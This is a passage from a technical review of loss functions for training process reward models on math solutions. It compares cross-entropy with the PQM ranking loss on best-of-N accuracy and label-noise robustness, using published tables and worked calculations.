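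The derivation also treats all correct prefixes of the same length as equally promising, although $g$ is an average over the correct steps the policy might take. A correct step can still lower the success probability, for example by rearranging an equation into a form that is harder to solve. So the loss imposes on every solution an order that holds only on average.

Li and Li checked the order with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct standing in for the ideal policy. They took 128 correct and 128 incorrect solutions, each with more than six steps, and sampled 32 rollouts from every step. Success rates were generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones. The average rate rose over successive correct steps and mostly fell over successive wrong ones. Correct prefixes also led to correct next steps more often than wrong prefixes did.

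This is evidence for the large gap between correct and wrong steps and for the average direction of the smaller changes. It does not show that individual solutions follow the order, because the averages at each position combine many solutions. Even 32 rollouts would be too few to check the order in a single solution, because at a success probability of 0.5 the estimated rate has a standard deviation of 0.09, which is larger than the rise from one correct step to the next in the 5% example.

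### The loss

Let $c_1,c_2,\dots$ be the correct steps of a solution in the order they appear, and let $W$ be the set of its wrong steps. Li and Li put an extra item $c_0$, the anchor, before the correct steps and fix its score at $Q_0=0$. The loss they use in practice is

$$L=-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|}\log\frac{e^{Q_{c_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t}e^{Q_{c_q}}+\sum_{w\in W}e^{Q_w+\zeta}}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of correct steps and $\zeta$ is the margin. If the first step is already wrong, $|C|$ is 0 and an implementation needs another divisor.

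At $\zeta=0$, this is the loss of the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer rankings. The model builds a ranking from the top down, drawing each item from those that remain with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. The loss is the negative log-probability of drawing the last correct step first, then the earlier correct steps in reverse order, then the anchor. The order of the wrong steps doesn't affect the loss because it doesn't include any draws after the anchor.

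In this example, a solution has two correct steps that score 0.5 and 1.0 and a wrong step that scores −1.0. The table shows the probability of each choice and its contribution to the loss.

| Item to pick | Its rivals | Probability, ζ = 0 | Loss, ζ = 0 | Probability, ζ = 2 | Loss, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second correct step | First correct step, anchor, wrong step | 0.474 | 0.747 | 0.336 | 1.090 |
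| First correct step | Anchor, wrong step | 0.547 | 0.604 | 0.307 | 1.180 |
| Anchor | Wrong step | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 1.313 |
| Sum divided by 2 | | | 0.83 | | 1.79 |

The scores are already in the right order, but the loss at $\zeta=2$ is more than twice as high as without the margin because the wrong step counts as if it had scored 1.0 instead of −1.0. The margin therefore strengthens the gradients even when the order is right. Adding it changes the gradient on the wrong step's score from 0.23 to 0.79, on the first correct step's from −0.08 to −0.24, and on the second's from −0.26 to −0.33.

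A margin of $\zeta$ multiplies the weight of each wrong step in the denominator by $e^{\zeta}$, which is about 7 at $\zeta=2$, 55 at $\zeta=4$ and 9 million at $\zeta=16$. Because the weights are summed, $n$ wrong steps with equal scores have the same effect as one wrong step with that score and a margin of $\zeta+\ln n$. The loss is therefore stricter for an early error followed by many more steps labelled wrong than for a late error.

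The loss also has more in common with binary cross-entropy than its derivation suggests. With a single wrong step, the anchor's term is

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{Q_w+\zeta}}=-\log\big(1-\sigma(Q_w+\zeta)\big)$$

This is the cross-entropy of a step labelled 0 with $\zeta$ added to its raw score. For a solution with only one step, which is correct, the loss is $-\log\sigma(Q_{c_1})$, the ordinary cross-entropy for a label of 1. PQM therefore still compares steps with a fixed reference point, but it adds a margin for the wrong steps, direct comparisons between correct and wrong steps, and an order among the correct ones.

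### Why best-of-N needs the anchor

Training only the order of steps within each solution would leave the overall level of that solution's scores arbitrary. For example, one candidate might have two correct steps scored 1 and 2, while another has correct steps scored 6 and 7 and a wrong step scored 3. Both candidates' steps are ranked correctly, but best-of-N selection by minimum score would pick the flawed candidate, because its minimum is 3 and the correct candidate's is 1.

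The anchor prevents this because all candidates for one problem share the same starting value. If the true starting value is $v$, setting $Q_0=0$ amounts to subtracting $v$ from the Q-value of every step in every candidate, so the same candidate still has the highest minimum. The anchor also trains correct steps in every candidate to score above 0 and wrong steps to score below it. In the flawed candidate above, the anchor's term alone would be 5.0 at $\zeta=2$, and training would push the wrong step's score down.

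Adding the same amount to all of a solution's Q-values keeps the steps in the same order but changes the PQM loss, because the anchor stays at zero. In the worked case with $\zeta=2$, raising all three step scores by 2 increases the loss from 1.79 to 2.52, and lowering them by 2 increases it to 1.98. Zhang, Shan and colleagues object that PQM scores have no consistent meaning across solutions because such a shift preserves the order, but this does not account for the change in the loss.

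The objection is stronger when comparing solutions to different problems, which best-of-N never does. An easy problem with a starting probability of 0.9 and a hard one with a starting probability of 0.1 both get an anchor of 0, although their true log-odds are 2.20 and −2.20. Zhang, Shan and colleagues pooled solutions to different problems and found that their conditional reward model ranked correct solutions nearer the top than the baselines did.

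Even for one problem, the anchor fixes the scale only loosely. The loss pushes the scores of correct steps above zero and those of wrong steps well below it, but not by any exact distance. The scores are usually enough to separate a sound candidate from a flawed one. They are less useful for choosing between two unfinished solutions that both look correct so far, which a search often has to do.

### Scores for the running example

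Li and Li published PQM's scores for the seven-step solution whose fourth step has a sign error. The table compares them with the cross-entropy scores given earlier.

| Step | True label | Cross-entropy score | PQM score, σ(Q) | PQM raw score, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.916 | 0.424 | −0.308 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.882 | 0.487 | −0.053 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.848 | 0.482 | −0.070 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.628 | 0.004 | −5.445 |
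| 5 | 0 | 0.584 | 0.004 | −5.493 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.489 | 0.002 | −6.164 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.001 | −6.811 |

PQM's score falls from 0.482 to 0.004 at the error. In raw scores, the fall is 5.4, compared with 1.2 for cross-entropy. Part of the difference comes from the margin, which pushes the scores of wrong steps further down whether or not the PRM is better at recognizing them. A large fall is evidence of better error detection only if correct steps do not have similar falls.

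The three correct steps score only 0.42 to 0.49, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject all of them and place the first error at step 1. Any threshold above 0.004 and up to 0.424 would find the error in step 4. PQM's scores need their own threshold because the anchor makes a score of 0.5 mean that the solution is as promising as it was at the start. The theory predicts only small rises from there.

The theory predicts rises, though, and these three steps are slightly below the starting value. The form of the loss may contribute to this. It compares each correct step with every earlier correct step, so the terms for later steps push an early step's score down. In a correct seven-step solution with every score at 0, the gradient of the loss is 0.10 with respect to the first step's score and −0.125 with respect to the last step's. Training on that solution would initially lower the first step's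 score even though its label is 1.

The cross-entropy scores fall from 0.916 to 0.848 over the correct steps. They estimate the chance of no error so far, which tends to fall as a solution gets longer. Li and Li consider the drop a fault because, by their theorem, values should rise, but the theorem is about the chance of reaching the right answer.

The paper also gives PQM's raw scores for four other solutions to the same problem, all generated by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Only the first one in the table has the right answer, $x=5$.

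| Final answer | Raw scores of the steps | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.25, −0.01, −0.02, 0.08, 0.16, −0.44, −1.41 | −1.41 |
| No solution | −0.35, −0.12, −1.28, −1.40, −3.64 | −3.64 |
| 5 and −1 | −0.30, −0.03, −4.88, −5.50, −6.38 | −6.38 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.04, 0.10, 0.23, −4.38, −4.50, −6.50 | −6.50 |
| 5 and 1 (running example) | −0.31, −0.05, −0.07, −5.45, −5.49, −6.16, −6.81 | −6.81 |

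Choosing the best of the five solutions by minimum step score would easily pick the correct one. The individual step scores are less reliable. In the "no solution" candidate, the first error is in step 3, which expands the square incorrectly and gets a raw score of −1.28. The last step of the correct solution gets a lower score, −1.41, so no threshold could accept that step and reject the incorrect one.

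The scores of the correct solution also violate the order that the loss is meant to produce, since the last step should have the highest score but has the lowest. The same happens in the other fully correct solution that Li and Li print, for a problem about perfect cubes. Its first four steps score between −0.54 and −0.27, and its last step scores −1.60. One possible reason is that the last step states the answer, and every training solution with a wrong answer has a last step labelled 0. Two examples can't show how common this is, but they suggest that PQM can select the right solution without having learned the full order.

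### Best-of-N results

For the main experiments, Li and Li trained each PRM on Math-Shepherd, starting from the 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-Math-7B-base. Three language models, or generators, each wrote 128 solutions per problem, and Li and Li used the minimum step score to choose which one to keep. The table gives accuracy on the 500 MATH problems. The squared-error column is for PRMs trained with the same 0 or 1 labels as cross-entropy.

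| Generator | N | Outcome model | Squared error | Cross-entropy | PQM, ζ = 2 | PQM, ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 8 | 32.8 | 33.2 | 33.6 | 34.8 | 36.2 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 128 | 38.2 | 38.4 | 42.0 | 41.2 | 44.6 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 8 | 24.0 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 128 | 28.2 | 34.0 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 8 | 45.0 | 41.6 | 43.6 | 47.6 | 47.2 |
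| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 128 | 43.2 | 38.0 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 47.8 |

With Llama at $N=128$, accuracy rose from 39.8% with the cross-entropy PRM to 51.4% with the ranking PRM. This is the paper's headline result and by far the largest gain in the table. At $N=8$, the same two PRMs scored 43.6% and 47.6%. The gap widened partly because the cross-entropy PRM got worse with more candidates to choose from. At $N=128$, it did worse than the outcome model and only 2.4 points better than a single Llama solution, which was right 37.4% of the time.

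With the other two generators, PQM with $\zeta=4$ beat cross-entropy by 2.6 and 2.0 points at $N=128$, or 13 and 10 problems. With $\zeta=2$, the setting behind the headline result, it trailed by 0.8 and 2.0 points. PQM with $\zeta=4$ was also 8.0 points ahead of cross-entropy with the generator discussed above. Using this one trained PQM for all three generators is fairer than picking the better margin for each, though a researcher could not have used the theory to choose 4 in advance.

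PQM's lead was more consistent across margins on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems. At $N=128$, PQM beat cross-entropy at both margins on all three models' solutions. With the better margin, it led by 4.3 points on MetaMath's solutions, 3.5 on MuggleMath's and 1.6 on Llama's. At $N=8$, the leads were 3.2, 3.5 and 0.4 points.

Squared error scored lower than cross-entropy in every row of the MATH table, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Since both PRMs learned from the same hard labels, this compares the two losses more directly than the soft-label experiments by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues do. Li and Li also trained a squared-error PRM on values from a tree search. Its accuracy was much lower for the two smaller generators, but half of its training solutions came from the search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

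The choice of base model mattered at least as much as the choice of loss. With $\zeta=4$ and 128 Llama solutions, PQMs built on six base models scored from 39.4% (Qwen2-Math-1.5B) to 55.0% (DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL). The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Math-1.5B reached 51.0%, higher than the 7-billion-parameter base model in the main experiment. The researchers did not train cross-entropy PRMs on the other base models, so these results don't show whether PQM's advantage would persist there.

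In beam search, where the PRM chose among unfinished solutions to the MATH problems, using PQM instead of cross-entropy raised accuracy from 26.4% to 31.6% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 24.2% to 29.2% with Eurus-7B-SFT. The gains are about the same size for both generators, which makes them more convincing than the one large best-of-N result.

Li and Li also compared how the two PRMs ordered the steps. The PRMs agreed on the full order in only 29% of test solutions. They never ranked all the candidates for a problem in the same order, but this is unsurprising with so many candidates, since swapping any two would count as a difference. These results don't show which PRM's rankings were better.

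Their Hugging Face page has the trained PQMs for both margins and the solutions from all three generators, so others can rescore the same candidates. Other groups have since trained their own PRMs with the loss, including Zhang, Shan and colleagues, *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) and *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026).

### What the margin and the wrong steps contribute

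Li and Li varied the loss in a second set of experiments. To save compute, they left out solutions of 512 tokens or more, which reduced the training data from about 440,000 solutions to 390,000. The table shows best-of-128 accuracy on the MATH problems.

| Version of the loss | ζ | MetaMath | MuggleMath | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 36.4 | 28.0 | 46.6 |
| Standard | 2 | 43.8 | 37.4 | 50.4 |
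| Standard | 4 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 48.2 |
| Standard | 8 | 44.6 | 38.8 | 46.0 |
| Standard | 16 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Also ranks the wrong steps | 4 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 46.0 |
| Also ranks the wrong steps | 8 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 37.4 |
| Uses only the first wrong step | 4 | 40.8 | 38.6 | 49.8 |
| Uses only the first wrong step | 8 | 41.0 | 37.6 | 50.8 |

These results roughly show how much accuracy varies between training runs. At $\zeta=2$, the standard loss scored 2.6 points higher on MetaMath's solutions than in the main experiments, 2.4 points higher on MuggleMath's and 1.0 point lower on Llama's. The training data differed only by the missing long solutions, though the batch sizes may also have differed. These differences are about as large as PQM's lead over cross-entropy for the two smaller generators.

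The margin has a larger effect. Without it, PQM scored 36.4% and 28.0% for the smaller generators, below the 42.0% and 37.0% that the cross-entropy PRM scored in the main experiments. Ranking alone therefore does not explain PQM's results. At $\zeta=16$, accuracy fell again, because the wrong steps dominate the denominator and the order among correct steps has almost no influence on the loss.

Li and Li interpret this as a balance between separating correct steps from wrong ones and keeping the correct steps in order. The experiments show that the separation matters, but not whether the rising order does. Testing the order would require a version that keeps the anchor and the margin but compares each correct step only with the anchor and the wrong steps. If this version performed as well as PQM, the part of the theorem that ranks correct steps would be unnecessary for best-of-N.

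Adding a term for the order of the wrong steps lowered accuracy at both margins in the table. Li and Li blame the automatic labels after the first error. There is another possible cause. The added term, as the paper prints it, is

$$\sum_{t=2}^{|W|}\log\frac{e^{Q_{w_t}}}{\sum_{q=1}^{t}e^{Q_{w_q}}}$$

This rewards a later wrong step for scoring higher than the earlier ones, which reverses the theorem's order. To match the theorem, the denominator would have to run over step $w_t$ and the wrong steps after it. If the code followed the printed formula, the experiment tested the wrong order. This version also divides by the total number of steps instead of the number of correct steps, which gives flawed solutions less weight.

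The difference between the two versions was smaller in beam search. With Eurus-7B-SFT, Li and Li report these accuracies:

| Version of the loss | ζ = 1 | ζ = 2 | ζ = 4 | ζ = 8 | ζ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.4 | 27.8 | 28.8 | 28.4 | 25.6 |
| Also ranks the wrong steps | 24.8 | 26.0 | 28.0 | 28.2 | 26.6 |

Every setting beat the 24.2% of the cross-entropy PRM, so in this search PQM's advantage did not depend on finding the best margin.

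The version that uses only the first wrong step had mixed results in best-of-N. It was 3.6 to 3.8 points worse than the standard loss on MetaMath's solutions but better in three of the four comparisons on the other two generators. Including steps after the first error gave no consistent benefit, which fits the practice of masking them in cross-entropy training. Dropping them also removes the extra $\ln n$ from the effective margin, so the two versions may work best at different values of $\zeta$. The paper prints identical results for the first-wrong-step version at $\zeta=0$ and $\zeta=2$, probably by mistake, which leaves only the two larger margins to compare.

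### Less training data

To test whether PQM needs less data than cross-entropy, Li and Li trained models with each on random subsets of Math-Shepherd, using $\zeta=4$ for PQM. Each cell of the table gives best-of-128 accuracy on the MATH problems, first for cross-entropy and then for PQM.

| Share of the data | MetaMath | MuggleMath | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17.8 / 19.2 | 13.8 / 14.0 | 30.0 / 35.6 |
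| 50% | 19.8 / 19.4 | 13.0 / 14.2 | 29.0 / 32.6 |
| 75% | 33.6 / 38.0 | 31.6 / 37.4 | 38.8 / 46.0 |
| 100% | 42.0 / 44.6 | 37.0 / 39.0 | 39.8 / 47.8 |

With three quarters of the data, PQM was ahead by 4.4 to 7.2 points. It had no consistent advantage with half the data or less. Across all three generators and five values of $N$, PQM was ahead in 13 of 15 comparisons with a quarter of the data, often by less than two points, but in only 6 of 15 with half the data.

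The results for the smaller subsets are also hard to interpret because, with half the data or less, both PRMs did worse at $N=128$ than picking a solution at random. A random solution was right 24.4% of the time for MetaMath, 18.4% for MuggleMath and 37.4% for Llama. Accuracy with MetaMath's solutions rose by 14 to 19 points between 50% and 75% of the data. That looks more like a failure of the shorter training runs than a gradual effect of having fewer labels. Longer training on the same subsets would have helped to tell the two apart.

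## How each loss responds to wrong labels

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* describes cross-entropy as sensitive to noisy labels. Whether a ranking loss is less sensitive depends on the kind of labeling errors.

### How rollout labels go wrong

A rollout label can be wrong in two ways. A wrong step gets a false positive label of 1 if a rollout from it repairs the mistake and reaches the right answer. A correct step gets a false negative label of 0 if every rollout from it goes wrong later.

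Under the any-success rule, more rollouts make false positive labels more common and false negative labels rarer. The table shows this for rollouts that recover from a wrong step 5% of the time and succeed from a correct step 30% of the time. Its last column assumes equal numbers of correct and wrong steps.

| Rollouts per step | Wrong steps labelled correct | Correct steps labelled wrong | Share of labels that are right |
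|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.72 |

In Math-Shepherd, Wang and colleagues checked rollout-based labels against hand labels on 160 steps from GSM8K. The labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts and less accurate with more. Because the sample is small, the 86% has a standard error of 2.7 points. The conditions were also favourable, since the problems were easy and the model generating the rollouts had trained on them. Removing those questions from one such model's training data made its labels markedly worse.

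Labels for harder problems are less accurate. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared any-success labels with human ones on part of the PRM800K test set, using seven Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%, and was 63.1% for the largest model. If correct steps are as common in that subset as in PRM800K overall, labelling every step as correct would have matched the human labels more often.

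To study where label errors fall, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, had four models run eight rollouts from each step of the ProcessBench solutions. They then compared the first step with no successful rollout to the first error marked by experts. Labels that placed the error too early came mostly from problems that the completing model could rarely solve. For a strong Qwen model, labels that placed the error too late came mostly from problems the model usually solved, because it could often repair the mistake. Most misplaced labels on these problems were close to the true error. Label errors are therefore correlated across the steps of a solution and across the solutions to a problem.

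### What cross-entropy learns from wrong labels

The simplest model of label noise ignores these correlations. Let $c$ be the probability that a step is correct, given everything the network can see. Assume that wrong steps get the label 1 at rate $a$ and correct steps get the label 0 at rate $b$, whatever the step or problem. The probability that the label is 1 is then

$$s=(1-b)\,c+a\,(1-c)=a+(1-a-b)\,c$$

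Cross-entropy pushes the score towards the probability of the label, so an ideal classifier outputs $s$ instead of $c$. As long as $a+b<1$, $s$ rises with $c$, so the noise does not change the order of the steps.

The noise does change what a threshold means. With $a=0.3$ and $b=0.05$, close to the eight-rollout row above, scores run from 0.30 to 0.95. A score of 0.5 corresponds to

$$c=\frac{0.5-0.3}{1-0.3-0.05}\approx 0.31$$

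so a step with only a 31% chance of being correct passes. To accept only steps that are more likely correct than wrong, the threshold would have to be 0.625. A small set of human labels is enough to find such a threshold, with no change to the loss.

In best-of-N, selection by the minimum or the last step's score is also unaffected, because both depend only on the order of the scores. Selection by the product can change. For example, if one solution has six steps that each have a 0.7 chance of being correct, and another has five steps that are certain to be correct and one with a 0.1 chance, the true products are 0.118 and 0.100. With the noisy scores they become 0.185 and 0.282, so the second solution is selected instead of the first.

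A pairwise loss has no advantage under this kind of noise, because with unlimited data both losses lead to the same ranking of steps. If the training pairs have opposite labels, the ideal difference between two steps' scores is the difference between the log-odds of their noisy probabilities. For steps with $c=0.9$ and $c=0.1$, the noise shrinks that difference from 4.39 to 2.59 but doesn't change its sign.

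With limited models, neither loss has a general guarantee. AUC, a standard measure of ranking, is the chance that a random correct item outscores a random wrong one. Menon and colleagues proved in 2015 that the classifier with the best AUC on corrupted labels also has the best AUC on clean ones, as *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) recounts. This holds when the measure counts ranking errors directly. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) shows that it may fail for the smooth losses used in training unless they are symmetric, meaning that $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ is constant. Cross-entropy and the Bradley-Terry loss both use $\log(1+e^{-z})$, which is not symmetric.

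### When comparing steps helps

Comparisons have a clearer advantage when the noise differs between problems, because a shift that affects all of a problem's scores equally cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Suppose that on an easy problem the success rate is 1.0 for a correct step and 0.6 for a wrong one, and that on a hard problem the rates are 0.3 and 0.05. No single threshold separates the correct steps from the wrong ones. But the pairwise target that Luo and colleagues derived would be 0.70 on the easy problem and 0.625 on the hard one, both above 0.5, so the correct step would rank higher in each pair.

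This advantage depends on keeping the success rates. With eight rollouts and the any-success rule, the wrong step on the easy problem gets a label of 1 in more than 99.9% of cases. Both steps then have the same label, so a loss that pairs steps by hard labels provides no training signal for ranking them. PQM's training on Math-Shepherd used hard labels of this kind, so it could not benefit from the difference between success rates of 1.0 and 0.6.

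A pointwise loss can also correct for difficulty if the labels are adjusted first. Ding and colleagues divide a step's success rate by the completing model's solve rate for the whole problem, and cap the result at 1. If the solve rates in the example were 0.9 for the easy problem and 0.25 for the hard one, the correct step in each problem would have a new target of 1, while the wrong steps would have targets of 0.67 and 0.2. Any threshold between 0.67 and 1 would then separate the correct steps from the wrong ones.

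Another argument for comparisons is that reversing a pair takes two label errors. Assume that each label flips independently with probability 0.2, and consider one correct step and one wrong one. Both labels are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04. Otherwise the labels agree and the steps form no pair. Among the pairs that remain, the share in the wrong order is

$$\frac{0.04}{0.64+0.04}\approx 0.059$$

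So a 20% error rate in the labels produces only about 6% reversed pairs. With $a=0.3$ and $b=0.05$, the figure is 2.2%.

Two steps with opposite labels can both be correct or both be wrong. If half of all steps are correct and the pairs are random, this happens in 32% of oppositely labelled pairs. The preference between the two steps is then arbitrary, so these pairs add noise to the gradients but don't push them in a systematic direction.

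Cross-entropy provides much of the same protection. When two steps have the same score $p$, their gradients are $p-y_a$ and $p-y_b$, which differ by $y_b-y_a$. Equal scores are therefore pushed apart only when the labels differ, as in a pairwise loss. If the labels agree, both scores move together, which can make the threshold wrong but doesn't affect the order. This makes the 6% figure a weaker argument for pairwise losses than it appears. The figure also assumes that errors in the two labels are independent.

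### When ranking the steps of one solution hurts

Wrong labels often fall on the steps where they do the most harm to a ranking loss. In the running example, one lucky rollout gives the sign slip in step 4 the label 1, which makes it the last step labelled correct. The Q-value ranking loss is lowest when that step has the highest score, so minimising it pushes the slip's score above those of the three correct steps before it.

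The table shows the gradients at PQM's published scores for this solution, assuming a margin of 2. A negative gradient means training raises the score. The cross-entropy loss is averaged over the seven steps.

| Step | True label | Any-success label | Q-value loss, true labels | Q-value loss, any-success labels | Cross-entropy, true labels | Cross-entropy, any-success labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
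| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.044 | 0.020 | −0.082 | −0.082 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.134 | −0.034 | −0.073 | −0.073 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −0.249 | −0.123 | −0.074 | −0.074 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.022 | −0.250 | 0.001 | −0.142 |

Both losses now raise the score of the wrong step. With cross-entropy, the false label affects only that step's gradient, although the resulting update will also distort other steps' scores through the shared network weights. With the Q-value loss, the false label also halves the upward push on step 3's score and starts to lower step 1's. If the labels place the error two steps late, this loss trains the model to rank two wrong steps above every correct one. The late labels that Ding and colleagues found shortly after the true error have this effect.

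A correct step with a success probability of 0.25 has a 10% chance that all eight rollouts fail, which gives it a false label of 0. In a correct solution with ten such steps, the chance that at least one gets this label is 65%. Many training sets then mark every later step as wrong too, so one unlucky batch of rollouts can produce a run of false labels. These labels harm training with all of the losses, but a loss that ranks wrong steps among themselves also imposes an order on the mislabeled steps, which may be one reason PQM did worse with that ranking term.

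PQM learned to recognize mistakes despite these errors. Li and Li trained it on Math-Shepherd labels, which contain false positives like the one in the example, and it still gave the sign slip a raw score of −5.4. Across many solutions, the accurate labels evidently outweighed the wrong ones. The problem affects pairs of alternative steps less, because each alternative has its own rollouts and comparing them does not require scores to rise along a solution.

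### Correcting the labels and keeping cross-entropy

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, published in January 2026, keeps cross-entropy and corrects the labels in two stages. The researchers generated 128,000 solutions with about a million steps and ran eight rollouts per step. To reduce false positive labels, a 7-billion-parameter judge model then read the successful rollouts. If a later step in a rollout explicitly corrected the step under test, the researchers counted that rollout as a failure for the step. In the comparison with PRM800K's human labels, this correction raised agreement to between 66.7% and 71.0%, depending on the models, so about three labels in ten were still wrong.

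In the second stage, the PRM trained on the corrected labels scores every step again. Wherever a score differs from its label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, and training repeats. The threshold was 0.3 in the first round, then 0.2 and 0.1.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter PRM. The middle columns cover the MATH part of ProcessBench, and the best-of-8 solutions come from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

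| Training labels | Average F1 on ProcessBench | First errors found | Correct solutions passed | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rollout labels | 30.4 | 21.5 | 77.8 | 71.5 |
| Corrected by the judge | 44.3 | 41.9 | 78.5 | 74.7 |
| Also revised by the PRM | 57.4 | 55.2 | 79.8 | 75.9 |

Average F1 rose by 27 points with no change of loss. A threshold shift cannot explain the gain, because the PRM found far more errors and also accepted slightly more correct solutions. The effect on answer selection was smaller, and the final PRM only matched majority voting, which scored 75.8%.

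Replacing labels with the model's own scores works only if large disagreements come more often from wrong labels than from wrong scores. In the running example, step 4 has the false label 1 and a cross-entropy score of 0.628, so the first round would lower its label to 0.628. But steps 5 to 7, with scores of 0.584, 0.489 and 0.399, also differ from their labels by more than 0.3, so the rule would replace their correct labels of 0 with those scores. If training continues from the same model, the gradient at each replaced label starts at zero, so the rule initially has the same effect as dropping the steps where the scores and labels differ most.

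Ding and colleagues use their findings about where errors occur to decide which steps get soft labels. The two steps before the first step with no successes are labelled with their success rate divided by the solve rate, and earlier steps are labelled 1. With the invented counts of the running example and a solve rate of 0.8, the labels would be 1, 1, 1, 0.16, 0, 0 and 0. This catches the sign slip without lowering the labels of the correct steps. In their experiments, a distance of two worked better than using only hard labels or only soft labels, which suggests that soft labels are most useful near a suspected error.

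A PRM trained on 101,000 examples, labelled using rollouts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, had an average F1 of 56.8 on ProcessBench, against 56.5 for one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on rollouts found 44.9% of the first errors but passed only 45.4% of the correct solutions, while the one trained on human labels found 35.7% and passed 87.3%. This training made the classifier stricter, and its average F1 doesn't show how many correct solutions it rejected.

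*FreePRM*, which labels every step by whether the final answer is correct, gives the last step extra weight in the loss. That step's label is probably the most reliable.

### Labels that rest on one or two successes

Removing doubtful examples is another option. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) studied this on 565,000 solutions to problems that combine text and images. Each step was labeled 1 if any of its 16 rollouts succeeded, and only 3.6% of the steps were labeled 0. It concludes that positive labels on steps with very low success rates act like flipped labels.

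The researchers' analysis of gradient noise assumes that labels flip at a rate $\eta$ in both directions. If an ideal model gives a step the probability $q^*$ of being correct, the expected squared gradient with respect to its raw score is

$$(1-4\eta)\,q^*(1-q^*)+\eta$$

For a step with $q^*=0.98$, this is 0.02 without noise and 0.20 with $\eta=0.2$. Flipped labels therefore make the gradients much noisier even on steps where an ideal model would be nearly certain.

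One way to decide which positive labels to trust is to estimate the chance that a step's true success probability is below some cut-off. If all success probabilities are equally likely beforehand, a step with one success in 16 attempts has a 95% chance of being below 0.25. With eight successes, the chance is about 1%.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different quarters of the data and tested it on steps with human labels. The table shows the F1 score over all steps.

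| Training data | F1 |
|---|---|
| All solutions | 65.1 |
| Random quarter | 63.4 |
| Quarter with the lowest success rates | 64.2 |
| Quarter favouring solutions with both labels | 64.7 |
| Quarter with the most reliable positive labels | 62.8 |
| Quarter chosen for both labels and reliability | 65.5 |

The main direct evidence that weak positive labels do harm comes from comparing two quarters of the data. One had the lowest success rates and the other favoured mixed solutions, but they had similar shares of steps labelled as wrong (12.6% and 11.0%). The mixed quarter, which had higher success rates, scored 0.5 points higher. Results vary more than that between subsets, however. With another base model, for example, a random 15% of the data scored 59.8, while a random 10% scored 62.0. Reliability alone is also a poor guide to selecting data, since choosing only the most reliable positive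 labels did worse than choosing at random. The best selection combined reliability with a good mix of positive and negative labels, and matched the full data with as little as a tenth of the solutions.

The same study also shows that these labels are not all wrong, since changing them to 0 made the results worse. Raising the cut-off from one success to two lowered F1 from 65.1 to 64.3, and raising it to three lowered it to 63.0. Soft labels gave 61.5. The four settings ranked in the same order with the second base model. Steps with one or two successes are evidently a mixture of repaired mistakes and correct steps on hard problems. Leaving out some of the solutions that contain these steps avoids having to decide which of them are mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' filter similarly used a judge to remove disputed examples.

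### Experiments with known amounts of noise

No published experiment appears to compare cross-entropy with a ranking loss on the same solutions after adding step-label errors at a known rate. The available tests cover only parts of this comparison.

Jia and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some training solutions, but tested only their own loss, which learns from one label per solution. In a balanced set drawn from PRM800K, they replaced 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones and kept the label "correct". The average F1 on ProcessBench was 64.3 with clean labels and 62.4, 62.4, 62.8 and 62.0 at the four noise levels. Most of the drop came with the first 5%, and the score was higher at 15% than at 10%, so some of these differences are probably variation between training runs.

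The closest comparison of losses is for reward models that score whole responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that the Bradley-Terry loss did better with high-quality annotations, while classification losses were more robust as the error rate rose. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about reversed pairs. The result may not carry over to pairs built from separate step labels, because in preference data an annotator judges the pair directly and a single mistake reverses it. A 20% error rate therefore reverses 20% of pairs, compared with 6% when the steps are labeled separately.

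A direct test could corrupt PRM800K's human labels in three ways. If the labels are flipped independently, the derivations above predict little difference between the losses. If the first error is moved one or two steps later, they predict an advantage for cross-entropy over the Q-value loss. If the label error rate depends on the problem, they predict an advantage for pairs of alternative steps, provided that the labels still distinguish the two steps.

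## Comparing losses by step accuracy and best-of-N

The best evidence that one loss beats another comes from studies that train several PRMs on the same solutions and change only the loss. Three groups other than Li and Li have compared cross-entropy and the Q-value ranking loss in this way, or nearly so, and their results conflict.

### Same solutions, different losses

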